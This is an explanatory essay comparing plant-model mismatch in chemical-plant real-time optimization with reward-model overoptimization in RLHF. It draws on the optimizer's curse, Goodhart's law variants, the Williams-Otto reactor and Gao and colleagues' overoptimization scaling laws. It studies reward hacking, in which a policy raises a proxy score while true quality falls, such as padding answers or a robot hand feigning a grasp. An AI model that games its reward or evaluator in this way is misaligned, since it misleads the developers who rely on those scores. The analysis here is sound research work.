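# Plant optimizers and reward models: how optimization exploits model error, and which remedies carry over

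## Two kinds of optimizer that work from an imperfect model

Model-based optimization uses a model to compute which choice would turn out best. Refineries use it to set temperatures and flow rates. AI companies use a version of it to train chatbots, with a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer as the model. Both kinds of model are wrong in places, and optimization tends to choose options whose value the model overstates, because they look better than they are. Chemical engineers have worked on this problem, which they call plant-model mismatch, since the 1970s. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, it is usually called reward hacking or reward-model overoptimization, often with a reference to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

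### What a plant optimizer computes

The plant is the real process, with its reactors, columns and pumps. Operators can directly set a few quantities, called decision variables, such as the feed rate and coolant flow. These determine everything else, including purity, pressure and energy use. The optimizer searches for the most profitable settings that satisfy constraints, such as meeting the product's purity specification and keeping the pressure below the vessel's rating.

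In *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) write the cost and constraints as known functions of a plant's settings and measured outputs. Engineers don't know in advance how the outputs depend on the settings, so they build a model to predict the outputs. They usually optimize the settings on the model and then apply them to the plant. Marchetti and colleagues call this last step "quite hazardous" without further safeguards, because the settings are optimal for the model, which differs from the plant. The model may have the wrong parameter values or omit a phenomenon, or a disturbance may have changed the process since it was last checked. Real-time optimization (RTO) methods deal with this by bringing new measurements into the computation, usually by repeating it.

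The best operating point usually lies on a limit. A point away from the limits can be best only if profit stops rising there in every direction, but profit keeps rising with throughput until the equipment can take no more, as long as the product sells for more than the extra feed and energy cost. For example, a reactor runs at 60 + 2u degrees when the feed rate is u, must not exceed 100 degrees, and earns money in proportion to u. The best feed rate is 20, which puts the reactor exactly at the temperature limit. Engineers call a limit reached in this way an active constraint. If the model uses 1.9 instead of 2, the optimizer computes a feed rate of 21.05, and the plant runs at 102.1 degrees, which breaks the limit. If the model errs by the same amount in the other direction and uses 2.1, the feed rate is 19.05, which is safe but gives up about 5 percent of the profit.

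### What reward training computes

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy so that people like its responses better. People can't read the millions of samples that training generates, so developers collect a limited set of comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and marks the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each response a single number, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. Because only the differences are meaningful, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had to shift each reward model's scores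 so that the starting policy averaged zero before comparing models. A process engineer doesn't need this step because the plant's objective is already measured in dollars per hour.

There are two common ways to optimize against the reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the network's weights. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. In the loop described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, a penalty discourages drift from a reference policy (the model before this training), and an algorithm called PPO updates the weights in small steps. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats RLHF as exponential tilting, which raises or lowers the probability of each output by a factor exponential in its score. This makes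 reinforcement learning a softer version of best-of-n, since it shifts probability toward high-scoring responses instead of discarding all but the best. Gans notes that the tilt can amplify any mismatch between the learned reward and true quality.

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of new probability over old probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so taking a hundred times as many samples adds 4.5 nats.

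The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The true reward is what people want from the response. Experiments that need a number for the true reward use a gold reward, a stand-in that the optimizer has no access to.

### One notation for both

Let x be whatever the optimizer chooses. Write f(x) for its true value, f̂(x) for its value according to the model, and e(x) for the error, so that

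f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x).

The optimizer maximizes f̂, while f is what matters.

| Symbol | Plant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| x | operating conditions | response to a prompt |
| f | profit the plant earns | how good the response really is |
| f̂ | profit the process model predicts | proxy reward |
| g | limits on purity, pressure, temperature | usually none; requirements sit inside the score |

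Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Since c has the highest f̂, f(c) + e(c) is at least f(b) + e(b), and rearranging gives

f(b) − f(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b).

The left side is the loss, the value the optimizer gave up by choosing c. It can't exceed the difference between two errors. A model that overstates every option by the same amount therefore does no harm to the choice, however wrong its forecasts are. Only error that varies from option to option does harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly defines a proxy reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outputs. Loss differs from disappointment, which is e(c), the chosen option's predicted value minus its actual value.

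Constraints need a separate error term. If the plant must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0, the optimizer enforces ĝ(x) ≤ 0, where ĝ = g + e_g. An error in the objective alone reduces profit but keeps the plant within its limits, whereas an error in a constraint can put the plant outside them, as in the 102-degree reactor. The RLHF set-up that Gao and colleagues study has no g. It can express an absolute prohibition only as a lower score, so errors about prohibitions and errors about quality are both part of the same e.

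The two optimizers also differ in whether their results can be measured directly, which matters a good deal for the remedies. Once the plant has run at c for a while, its instruments measure f(c) and g(c) with some noise, but no instrument measures the quality of an essay. A developer can buy more human judgments, but Gao and colleagues point out that these may also miss what the person wanted. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

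### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a plant has three candidate operating points, each of which would actually earn 100 (in thousands of dollars a day). The model's estimates are right on average, with independent errors of standard deviation 5. If the estimates are 97, 101 and 106, the optimizer chooses the point estimated at 106. Over many repetitions, the highest of the three estimates averages about 104.2, but the plant earns 100 every time. Choosing the highest estimate introduces this bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

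Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For options of equal true value with independent normal errors, they put the expected overestimate at 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces these figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. In the example, ten operating points would give a forecast of 107.7. The overestimate keeps growing more slowly as options are added, and a thousand would give about 116. A thousand options is not unusual for best-of-n sampling, where Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000.

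The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Loss is never negative, so the inequality above implies that e(c) is at least e(b). The estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so if they are unbiased, e(b) averages zero and e(c) must average zero or more. Ben-Haim's proof is similar.

Disappointment is close to its worst when the options are equally good. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the optimizer mostly picks it, and its estimate is unbiased. (Smith and Winkler's original figures for unequal options were wrong because of a simulation error; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them and found the same pattern.) Correlation between the errors also reduces disappointment. Suppose two options are each worth 100, and each is estimated at 95 or 105 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate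 is high three times out of four, and the chosen option's estimate averages 102.5. If the errors are always the same, it averages 100, so there is no disappointment on average. Neighboring operating points share the parameters of one process model, so their errors are strongly correlated, and a plant optimizer that searches ten thousand nearby settings produces less disappointment than one that chooses among ten thousand independent estimates.

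In the three-option example the loss is zero, since all the options were equally good. A manager would lose nothing by following the model's choice, but would be worse off after signing a supply contract based on the 104.2 figure.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, one of which is the curse. The paper calls it regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. The three operating points are the plant example. The same happens with a language model if its reward model has learned some of the mistakes and moods of the people who labeled the training data. The top answer out of sixteen then ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of those quirks.

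Statistics can correct this, at least in the forecast. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, an option's expected true value given its estimate is the overall mean plus a fraction of the amount by which the estimate exceeds that mean. The fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For example, if true profits across candidate operating points have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation, the fraction is one half, and a forecast of 110 should be lowered to 105. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism".

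The Bayes adjustment can change the decision as well as the forecast. Suppose a well-tested operating point has an estimate of 104 with an error of 2, and an untested one has an estimate of 106 with an error of 10. After the adjustment, the estimates are about 103.4 and 101.2, so the well-tested point wins. If all the errors are the same size, the ranking doesn't change and the adjustment only corrects the forecast. Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", while Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think it is the easiest of the four types to beat. These views are compatible because a Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment but adds no information about which option is best.

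It also depends on knowing how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of hard optimization depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Hard optimization may fail to advance the goal or may actively harm it, and long tails make harm more likely. Someone who assumes normal errors when the real ones have long tails will trust the very highest scores too much.

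In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes x out of the region where score and true value were related. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the model is a simplification that was good enough where the data lay. Suppose a plant's profit is 100 + 10x − x³, where x is the change in some setting from today's value, and all the historical data fall between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range the cubic term never exceeds 0.125, well below the noise in the meters, so the engineers use the straight line 100 + 10x. The equipment allows x to go up to 4. The optimizer sets x to 4, where the model predicts a profit of 140 but the plant earns 76, less than the 100 it earned before optimization. The true maximum is about 112, at x of about 1.8.

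In the second way, the model is correct over the range where it was built, but the process changes outside that range. In a distillation column, more vapor flow improves the separation until the rising vapor holds up the liquid that should be running down. Operators call this flooding, and past that point separation collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example that also applies to plant instruments, a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for.

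The language-model example comes from Gao and colleagues. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in those comparisons, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They also give a way to tell the two mechanisms apart. Under well-behaved independent noise, the true reward should keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so noise of that kind can't be the whole explanation, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

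Better statistics won't fix this problem. For the cubic plant, another ten years of data between −0.5 and 0.5 would determine the slope of the line very precisely but barely change the forecast of 140. The error bars would shrink, which if anything makes things worse, because they describe scatter around the line, not whether the line continues beyond the data. A careful Bayesian would reply that the prior should have allowed for curvature. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this works in principle if the prior reflects the real possibilities well enough, but they ask whether any prior can be trusted to account for the flaws in a proposal that an optimizer selected for scoring well under that same prior. That objection is hard to answer from existing data, so someone has to take measurements in the region the optimizer is moving toward or keep it out of that region.

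In causal Goodhart, the score correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the score doesn't advance the goal. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't add information. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues left this type out in 2022 because they thought their models were too weak to do it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that regressional Goodhart tends to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial. Success against the earlier types is therefore poor evidence about the later ones.

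### Two literatures

Research on plant optimization and research on reward models developed separately. Marchetti and colleagues trace their methods to a 1979 proposal for combining optimization with parameter estimation. In their related-work section, Gao and colleagues discuss specification gaming, overfitting, adversarial attacks and scaling laws, but nothing from process control. A direct comparison of real-time optimization with reward-model overoptimization may well exist, but it is not easy to find.

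The closest thing to one is a blog post, *The Reward Model Your Production Fine-Tune Loop Learned to Game* (2026). It describes a fine-tuning loop as a control system in which the deployed model is the process, the reward signal is the sensor, the training step is the controller and higher reward is the setpoint. The post calls Goodhart's law a control-theoretic guarantee, which is too strong, since the damage depends on how the error varies and on its tails. It also places the error in the sensor, whereas in a plant the main error is in the optimizer's model, and engineers use the sensors to correct it.

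Two research papers come close to this comparison. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares learning models for control with system identification, the engineering discipline of fitting models to measured behavior. *OPERA* (2026) examines overoptimization in optics laboratories where language-model agents run the experiments, and counts the cases in which an agent's score rises without any physical improvement, as measured against a withheld reference. Neither paper compares the remedies of process control with those of alignment. The pairings of remedies in the following sections are the author's own, except where the text credits a source.

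## A reactor optimizer whose model lacks a reaction

Process engineers usually test a new RTO method on the Williams-Otto reactor, a test problem that exists only as equations. One set of equations represents the plant, and a simpler set, with one fewer reaction, serves as the model. Because the plant is simulated, researchers can compute its true optimum and measure how far a method's profit falls short of it.

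### Three reactions in the plant, two in the model

Two raw materials, A and B, flow into a stirred tank and combine into an intermediate, C, which the optimizer's model leaves out. C then reacts with more B to make P, which earns most of the money, and E, which sells for little. But C also reacts with P to form G, which is waste.

| | Reaction | Rate constant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A + B → C | 1.6599 × 10⁶ exp(−6666.7/T) |
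| Plant | B + C → P + E | 7.2117 × 10⁸ exp(−8333.3/T) |
| Plant | C + P → G | 2.6745 × 10¹² exp(−11111/T) |
| Model | A + 2B → P + E | η₁ exp(−8077.6/T) |
| Model | A + B + P → G | η₂ exp(−12438.5/T) |

T is the reactor temperature in kelvin, and η₁ and η₂ are parameters that engineers fit to measurements.

The model is reasonable, because it is the plant's chemistry with the intermediate C cancelled out. Adding the plant's first two reactions gives A + 2B → P + E, and replacing C with A + B in the third gives A + B + P → G. At the best operating point C makes up only 1.5 percent of the mixture, so an engineer who never looked for it could easily write down the two-reaction scheme. Still, no choice of η₁ and η₂ makes the two schemes behave alike at all settings. Engineers call this mismatch a structural error, as opposed to a wrong parameter value in a model of the right form.

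The optimizer has two decision variables, the feed rate of B (F_B, in kilograms per second) and the reactor temperature. The feed rate of A stays at 1.8275. Profit, in dollars per second, is

f = 1143.38 X_P F + 25.92 X_E F − 76.23 F_A − 114.34 F_B,

where F is the total flow and X_P and X_E are the mass fractions of P and E in the outflow. No limit is active at the optimum in this version, so the best point is simply where profit stops rising. In the plant that happens at 4.787 kg/s and 89.7 °C, with a profit of 191.0.

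In Pannocchia's version of the reactor (*Steady-State Real-Time Optimization*, 2021), if engineers optimize the two-reaction model once and apply the answer, the plant earns 151.3 instead of a possible 193.2, a loss of 22 percent.

### Fitting, optimizing and fitting again

The obvious response is to use the plant's measurements to improve the model. Bonvin, François and Bunin (2013), in *Real-Time Optimization of Chemical Processes*, describe the usual way of doing this, the two-step method, as current industrial practice. The plant runs at its present settings x until it is steady, and instruments measure the outflow. The first step finds the parameters θ = (η₁, η₂) that minimize

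J(θ) = Σ (measured fraction − predicted fraction)²,

summed over the five species in the model. The second step finds the settings that maximize the predicted profit f̂(x, θ) with those parameters. Operators apply the new settings, wait for the plant to become steady and start again. Pannocchia gives one to six hours as the typical time scale for this layer of plant control.

The fit adjusts only two parameters because the composition at one steady state shows only how far each of the model's two reactions has gone. The numbers inside the exponentials have to come from elsewhere.

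Bonvin and colleagues show that the two-step method doesn't reach the plant's optimum on this reactor. In simulations without measurement noise, it settles at 4.805 kg/s and 84.0 °C. The feed rate is nearly right, but the reactor is almost six degrees too cold. Even when the method starts at the plant's true optimum, repeated measurement and refitting move the plant to this worse point.

Solving both sets of mass balances at the two points gives these profits, with the model's parameters as fitted at the point where the method settles:

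| Operating point | Model's forecast | Plant's actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the method settles (84.0 °C) | 193.7 | 181.2 |
| Plant's true optimum (89.7 °C) | 180.9 | 191.0 |

The loss is almost 10 dollars a second, or 5 percent. That is much less than 22 percent, although the two figures come from slightly different versions of the reactor. The fitted model ranks the two points in the wrong order, and it predicts higher earnings at its recommended point than the plant can achieve at any point.

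The fit is excellent by the usual standards, with every predicted mass fraction at the settling point within 0.6 percentage points of the measured one. The predicted fraction of P is off by only 0.15 points, but P is priced at 1,143 dollars a kilogram, so this error accounts for most of the 12 dollars by which the model overstates profit. The sum J gives a one-point error in P the same weight as a one-point error in waste.

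The size of the loss depends on details that have little to do with the plant, such as the exponents assumed in the model. With different exponents, the two-step method settles at a different operating point, in one case with a loss of just over 2 percent. In another simulation, the supply of A changed partway through. The method then moved the feed rate of B toward its new best value but moved the temperature away from its new best value.

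### Why refitting doesn't cure it

The fit makes the model agree with the plant at the current settings, but the optimizer also needs to know what would happen if the settings changed. In the notation used earlier, f̂ = f + e, so the slopes satisfy

∇f = ∇f̂ − ∇e.

Where the model's profit peaks, ∇f̂ is zero, so the slope of the plant's profit is −∇e. The plant is at its own peak only if the error is flat there. J doesn't include the slope of the error, so the fit can make the error small without making it flat. In the reactor, moving from the settling point to the true optimum raises the share of P from 10.85 to 10.95 percent, while the fitted model predicts a fall from 11.0 to 10.8. At 84 degrees, one more degree would raise the plant's profit by about 3 dollars a second but lower the model's predicted profit by 0.4.

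A smaller example shows that even a perfect fit can leave the plant at the wrong setting. Suppose a plant earns 100 − (u − 3)² at setting u, and the model is θ − (u − 1)², with θ to be fitted. The model's peak is at u = 1 whatever θ is. The plant earns 96 there, so the fit sets θ to 96. The forecast then matches the measurement exactly, and an audit of the forecast would find no error. The method stops at this setting, although the plant could earn 100 at u = 3.

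Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, explain what happens when the model has more freedom than this. Because the structural error varies with the operating conditions, the fitted parameters shift to compensate when those conditions change. Each fit is accurate near the conditions where engineers made it and less accurate farther away. The predicted slopes can diverge from the real ones and, in the worst case, have the opposite sign, so that following the model lowers the plant's performance at each step.

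More data would help if the model had the right form. The conference abstract *Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization* notes that a structurally correct model with identifiable parameters can take the plant to its optimum in a single iteration. If the structure is wrong, it says, where the method ends up is "anyone's guess". Bonvin and Srinivasan, in *On the Use of Models for Dynamic Real-Time Optimization*, add a second condition, that the plant's operating conditions vary enough to reveal all the uncertain parameters. They think both conditions are rarely met in practice. The second conflicts with the purpose of optimization, since a plant kept at its supposed best point produces little information about other operating points.

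### The model-adequacy criterion

Forbes and Marlin proposed a test for whether a model is good enough for this use. As Bonvin and colleagues state it, a model is adequate for an RTO method if it can produce a fixed point of that method at the plant's optimum. If the plant were already at its best settings, refitting such a model and re-optimizing could leave the plant there.

Let x* be the plant's true optimum. The model is adequate for the two-step method if some parameter values θ̄ satisfy all of the following:

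- ĝᵢ(x*, θ̄) = 0 for each limit i that is active in the plant at x*, and ĝᵢ(x*, θ̄) < 0 for every other limit.
- ∇ᵣf̂(x*, θ̄) = 0, and ∇ᵣ²f̂(x*, θ̄) is negative definite.
- ∂J/∂θ = 0 at θ̄ for measurements taken at x*, and ∂²J/∂θ² is positive definite there.

The first line requires the model to have the right active constraints. The second requires the model's predicted profit to peak at x*. The subscript r restricts the slope and curvature to directions that keep the active constraints active. (Bonvin and colleagues minimize a cost, so their curvature has the opposite sign.) The third line requires the fit to return these same parameter values.

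The Williams-Otto model fails on the third line. Setting η₁ to 1.07 × 10⁸ and η₂ to 1.42 × 10¹³ puts the model's peak exactly at the plant's optimum. But a least-squares fit to the compositions at that point gives about 1.52 × 10⁸ and 2.23 × 10¹³, and with those values the optimizer moves away from the optimum. With two settings and no active limits, the peak condition and the fit each supply two equations, which makes four equations for two unknowns. According to the abstract on model adequacy, there are usually too few degrees of freedom to satisfy every condition.

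An adequate model can still be wrong. For the plant that earns 100 − (u − 3)², the model 100 − 2(u − θ)² has twice the true curvature, but at u = 3 the fit gives θ = 3 and the optimizer stays there. Adequacy also doesn't guarantee that the method will reach the optimum. At u = 0 the plant earns 91, which fits θ = 2.12 and θ = −2.12 equally well. The first value moves the plant toward its optimum and the second moves it away. Checking the criterion requires x*, which the engineers are trying to find, so it is mainly useful in simulation.

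Bonvin and Srinivasan conclude, more encouragingly, that a model used for optimization only has to represent the optimality conditions well. In their example, a car must cover 1,000 meters and stop in the shortest time, but the model assumes a flat road when the real one has hills. The best plan is to accelerate fully to the speed limit, hold that speed, then brake fully, and hills of that size don't change the sequence. The model therefore identifies the right limits, and measurements from each run can be used to correct the braking point. The car stops at 1,020 meters on the first run. By the third, it stops at 1,000 meters in 34.68 seconds, the best possible time for someone who knows the hills.

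The reactor has no active limit to follow, so its correction has to come from measured slopes. Modifier adaptation corrects the model this way, and Bonvin and colleagues show that it reaches the plant's optimum with the same two-reaction model.

### A furnace wall at 250 degrees

Most plants do have active constraints, and there a wrong slope can break a limit, as it did in the 102-degree reactor. Suppose a furnace earns money in proportion to its throughput u, its wall temperature is 150 + u, and the wall must not exceed 250 degrees. The best throughput is 100. The model has the right form but the wrong slope:

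| Model's wall temperature | Throughput chosen | Actual wall temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 150 + 0.95u | 105.3 | 255.3 |
| 150 + u (correct) | 100 | 250 |
| 150 + 1.05u | 95.2 | 245.2 |

In all three rows the model predicts a wall temperature of exactly 250. The optimistic error (a slope of 0.95) and the pessimistic one (1.05) are equally large, but the pessimistic error loses money through lower throughput, while the optimistic one overheats the wall. Overheating may shorten the life of the tubes, cause an emergency shutdown or do something worse, and the objective includes none of these effects.

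Production figures make this harder to notice. The furnace with the optimistic model processes 5.3 percent more than the correct model would allow, so a manager who looks only at throughput would conclude that it has the best model of the three. If half of a company's furnaces had one kind of error and half had the other, average throughput would be 100.25, slightly above the true optimum, but half the furnaces would have walls that were too hot.

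Refitting does work here. A single measurement of 255.3 degrees at a throughput of 105.3 gives the correct slope, and the next optimization sets the throughput to 100. But the wall has to overheat first. To prevent this, engineers keep a margin below the limit, called back-off. If the model has a structural error, the violation may persist. When researchers limited the unreacted B leaving the Williams-Otto reactor, the two-step method converged very close to the constrained optimum but still violated the limit. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) uses another constrained version of the reactor and treats both limits as ones the plant must respect even during the search.

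So far the furnace has had only one way to raise throughput, and an error of unknown sign is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Overheating becomes more likely when the optimizer can choose among several routes. Suppose the plant can use any one of several furnaces, each with a true slope of 1, and the model's slope for each is independently 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability. The optimizer picks a furnace with the highest predicted throughput, so it picks one with a modeled slope of 0.95 if there is one. It stays within the limit only if every modeled slope is 1.05. The chance of overheating is 50 percent with one furnace, 75 percent with two and 99.9 percent with ten.

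This is the optimizer's curse applied to a constraint, and shared errors weaken it here too. If the slopes for all ten furnaces come from one heat-transfer formula, they are all wrong in the same direction and the chance goes back to 50 percent.

### Selection without intent

If exploiting a model's errors requires an agent that looks for weaknesses, the optimizer for the Williams-Otto reactor doesn't do it. It has no representation of the error and no goal that involves it. The model lacked the reaction before anyone ran the optimization, and the optimization doesn't change that. The fitted parameters do change, but only in response to the measurements.

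The optimizer's choice still depends on the model's error. An engineer who picked settings at random would land on overstated and understated points in the same proportion as they occur in the model. The optimizer chose a point that the model overstates by 12 dollars a second and passed over one that it understates by 10. The same happens with the ten furnaces, where on average half of the slopes are optimistic, but almost all of the chosen ones are.

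Underestimates of a point's profit also tend to persist, because the optimizer passes over the point and no measurement there contradicts the forecast. If the optimizer instead picks a point whose profit the model overestimates, the plant runs there and its instruments record the shortfall. The two-step method can therefore correct overestimates more easily than underestimates, provided the fit gives weight to the quantity that was wrong. In the reactor it doesn't, so the 12-dollar gap between forecast and actual profit persists, though anyone who compared the two numbers would see it.

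### Experience in operating plants

Practitioners have largely accepted two-step RTO despite these problems, according to *Design Methodology of Modifier-Adaptation RTO Systems*. The paper adds that convergence to the true plant optimum is very hard to ensure because the fitting and optimization steps aren't integrated. *Identifying structural mismatch for optimization models*, a thesis aimed at industrial users, credits RTO with major successes but reports that an application's performance tends to decline over time as the process changes in ways the model doesn't include.

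The thesis also offers a way to detect the problem. If a model has the right structure, its fitted parameters should stay about the same when operating conditions change, so if they change and the sensors aren't too noisy, the structure is probably wrong. The thesis tests this on a heat exchanger, a stirred reactor, a distillation column and an ethylene furnace. It also finds that reducing sensor noise raised profit by less than 0.4 percent in the cases it considers, whereas the losses in the Williams-Otto simulations were 2 to 5 percent. The processes differ, but the comparison suggests that improving the model would raise profit more than improving the instruments.

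In *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016), Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto used real, noisy plant data to examine how industrial two-step systems detect that a plant is steady, which parameters they adjust and how they test whether an optimization has converged. They conclude that operation will not really improve unless all these choices are made carefully, and they complain that the design of the system's structure and the tools for diagnosing it are neglected in commercial RTO software. A company could therefore run an optimizer for years without a reliable way to tell whether it was making money.

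Published figures for losses from model error at particular plants are hard to find, and the losses quoted above come from simulations. Violations like the 255-degree wall are probably rarer in practice than the arithmetic implies, because RTO seldom acts on equipment directly. In the standard arrangement, which Pannocchia describes, the optimizer sends targets to faster controllers that act every 30 to 120 seconds. If one of those controllers measures the wall temperature and enforces the limit, it will hold the furnace at 250 degrees whatever target the optimizer sends. This protection covers only limits that the plant can measure quickly. If a laboratory checks purity once a day, a violation could last until the next sample.

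Some of the best industrial results come from relying on the model for less. Bonvin and colleagues report on a one-ton polymerization reactor with a risk of runaway and a model too uncertain to trust in detail. The plant had been holding the temperature constant. Optimizing the rough model suggested holding it constant only while heat removal was the bottleneck, then letting it rise to its maximum at the end of the batch. The engineers kept this pattern and used measurements from each batch to adjust when to switch in the next. Batch time fell to 78 percent of its old value in the first batch, then to 72 and 65 percent.

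## A language model trained against a learned reward

Gao and colleagues simulated human judges because paying people to judge a chatbot's responses at every stage of training would cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions, and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold model did all the labeling that people do in ordinary RLHF, so the researchers could get the true reward of any response at any stage of optimization.

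### The experiment

The policy generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In their tests, adding one had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

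One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of a hundred, the highest-scoring response was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score on this prompt recovered with still more samples. Results on single prompts are erratic, and averages over many prompts are much smoother.

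### Two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues describe this with d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. Their fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β are positive numbers, fitted separately for each method and each reward model.

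The researchers tried several formulas before choosing these, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to a thousand samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning had no comparable test. It also can't hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

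Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the gold reward is βd.

The paper shows the fitted coefficients only in plots, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose that, for best-of-n, α is 0.5, β is 0.125, and the proxy score rises by 0.7 per unit of d. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

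| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.21 | 0.33 |

The gold reward peaks at 147 samples. Increasing the number to 60,000 raises the proxy reward by more than half but lowers the gold reward by a third. The peak is quite flat, so a developer who used a thousand samples would lose only 5 percent of the gold reward. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples.

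For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.16. Gold reward then peaks at 0.72, when d = 4.48 (a KL divergence of 20 nats). Beyond the peak, it falls more slowly than it does with best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n reward is back at zero whatever its coefficients are, while reinforcement learning still has 61 percent of its peak reward.

The position of the second peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.16 to 0.14 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gold reward there to 0.90. In the reinforcement-learning runs, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore gave the policy a later and higher peak, without changing the general shape of the curve.

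Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits the proxy's errors sooner, though they compared only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Best-of-n chooses among responses from the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes, such as a change of style that neither reward model scores, increase the divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much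 more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. The same limit of 10 nats could therefore be too loose for one method and too strict for the other.

### What α and β measure

The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is s, the gap between proxy and gold reward under best-of-n is

(s − α)d + βd².

Gao and colleagues interpret the first term as regressional Goodhart, the effect of selecting for noise. In the simplest case, noise accounts for a fixed share of every increase in the score, so the gold reward still follows a straight line, but with slope α instead of s. They attribute the second term mainly to extremal Goodhart because it grows faster than the distance, as one would expect if the proxy became less reliable as the policy moved further from the comparisons. Using the numbers in the table, noise contributes 0.24 to the gap at ten samples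 and the second term contributes 0.18, compared with 0.63 and 1.25 at 60,000 samples.

Under simple noise, when the proxy score rises by one unit, the expected gold reward rises by a fraction of a unit, the same fraction as in the Bayes adjustment for the optimizer's curse. That fraction may be small if the proxy is very noisy, but it is never negative, so this kind of noise can't cause the decline in gold reward.

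Their proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and that the errors are independent of them and either normal or confined to a narrow range. Errors with long tails can bend the curve downward, because an extremely high proxy score then mostly indicates an extremely large error, and the expected gold reward drifts back toward the average. The expected gold reward can't drop below the average as long as the errors are independent of the true reward and their distribution is symmetric with a single peak. But the fitted curves do go below the starting level if extended far enough, which requires errors that depend on the response, such as a bonus for length that continues after length has stopped helping.

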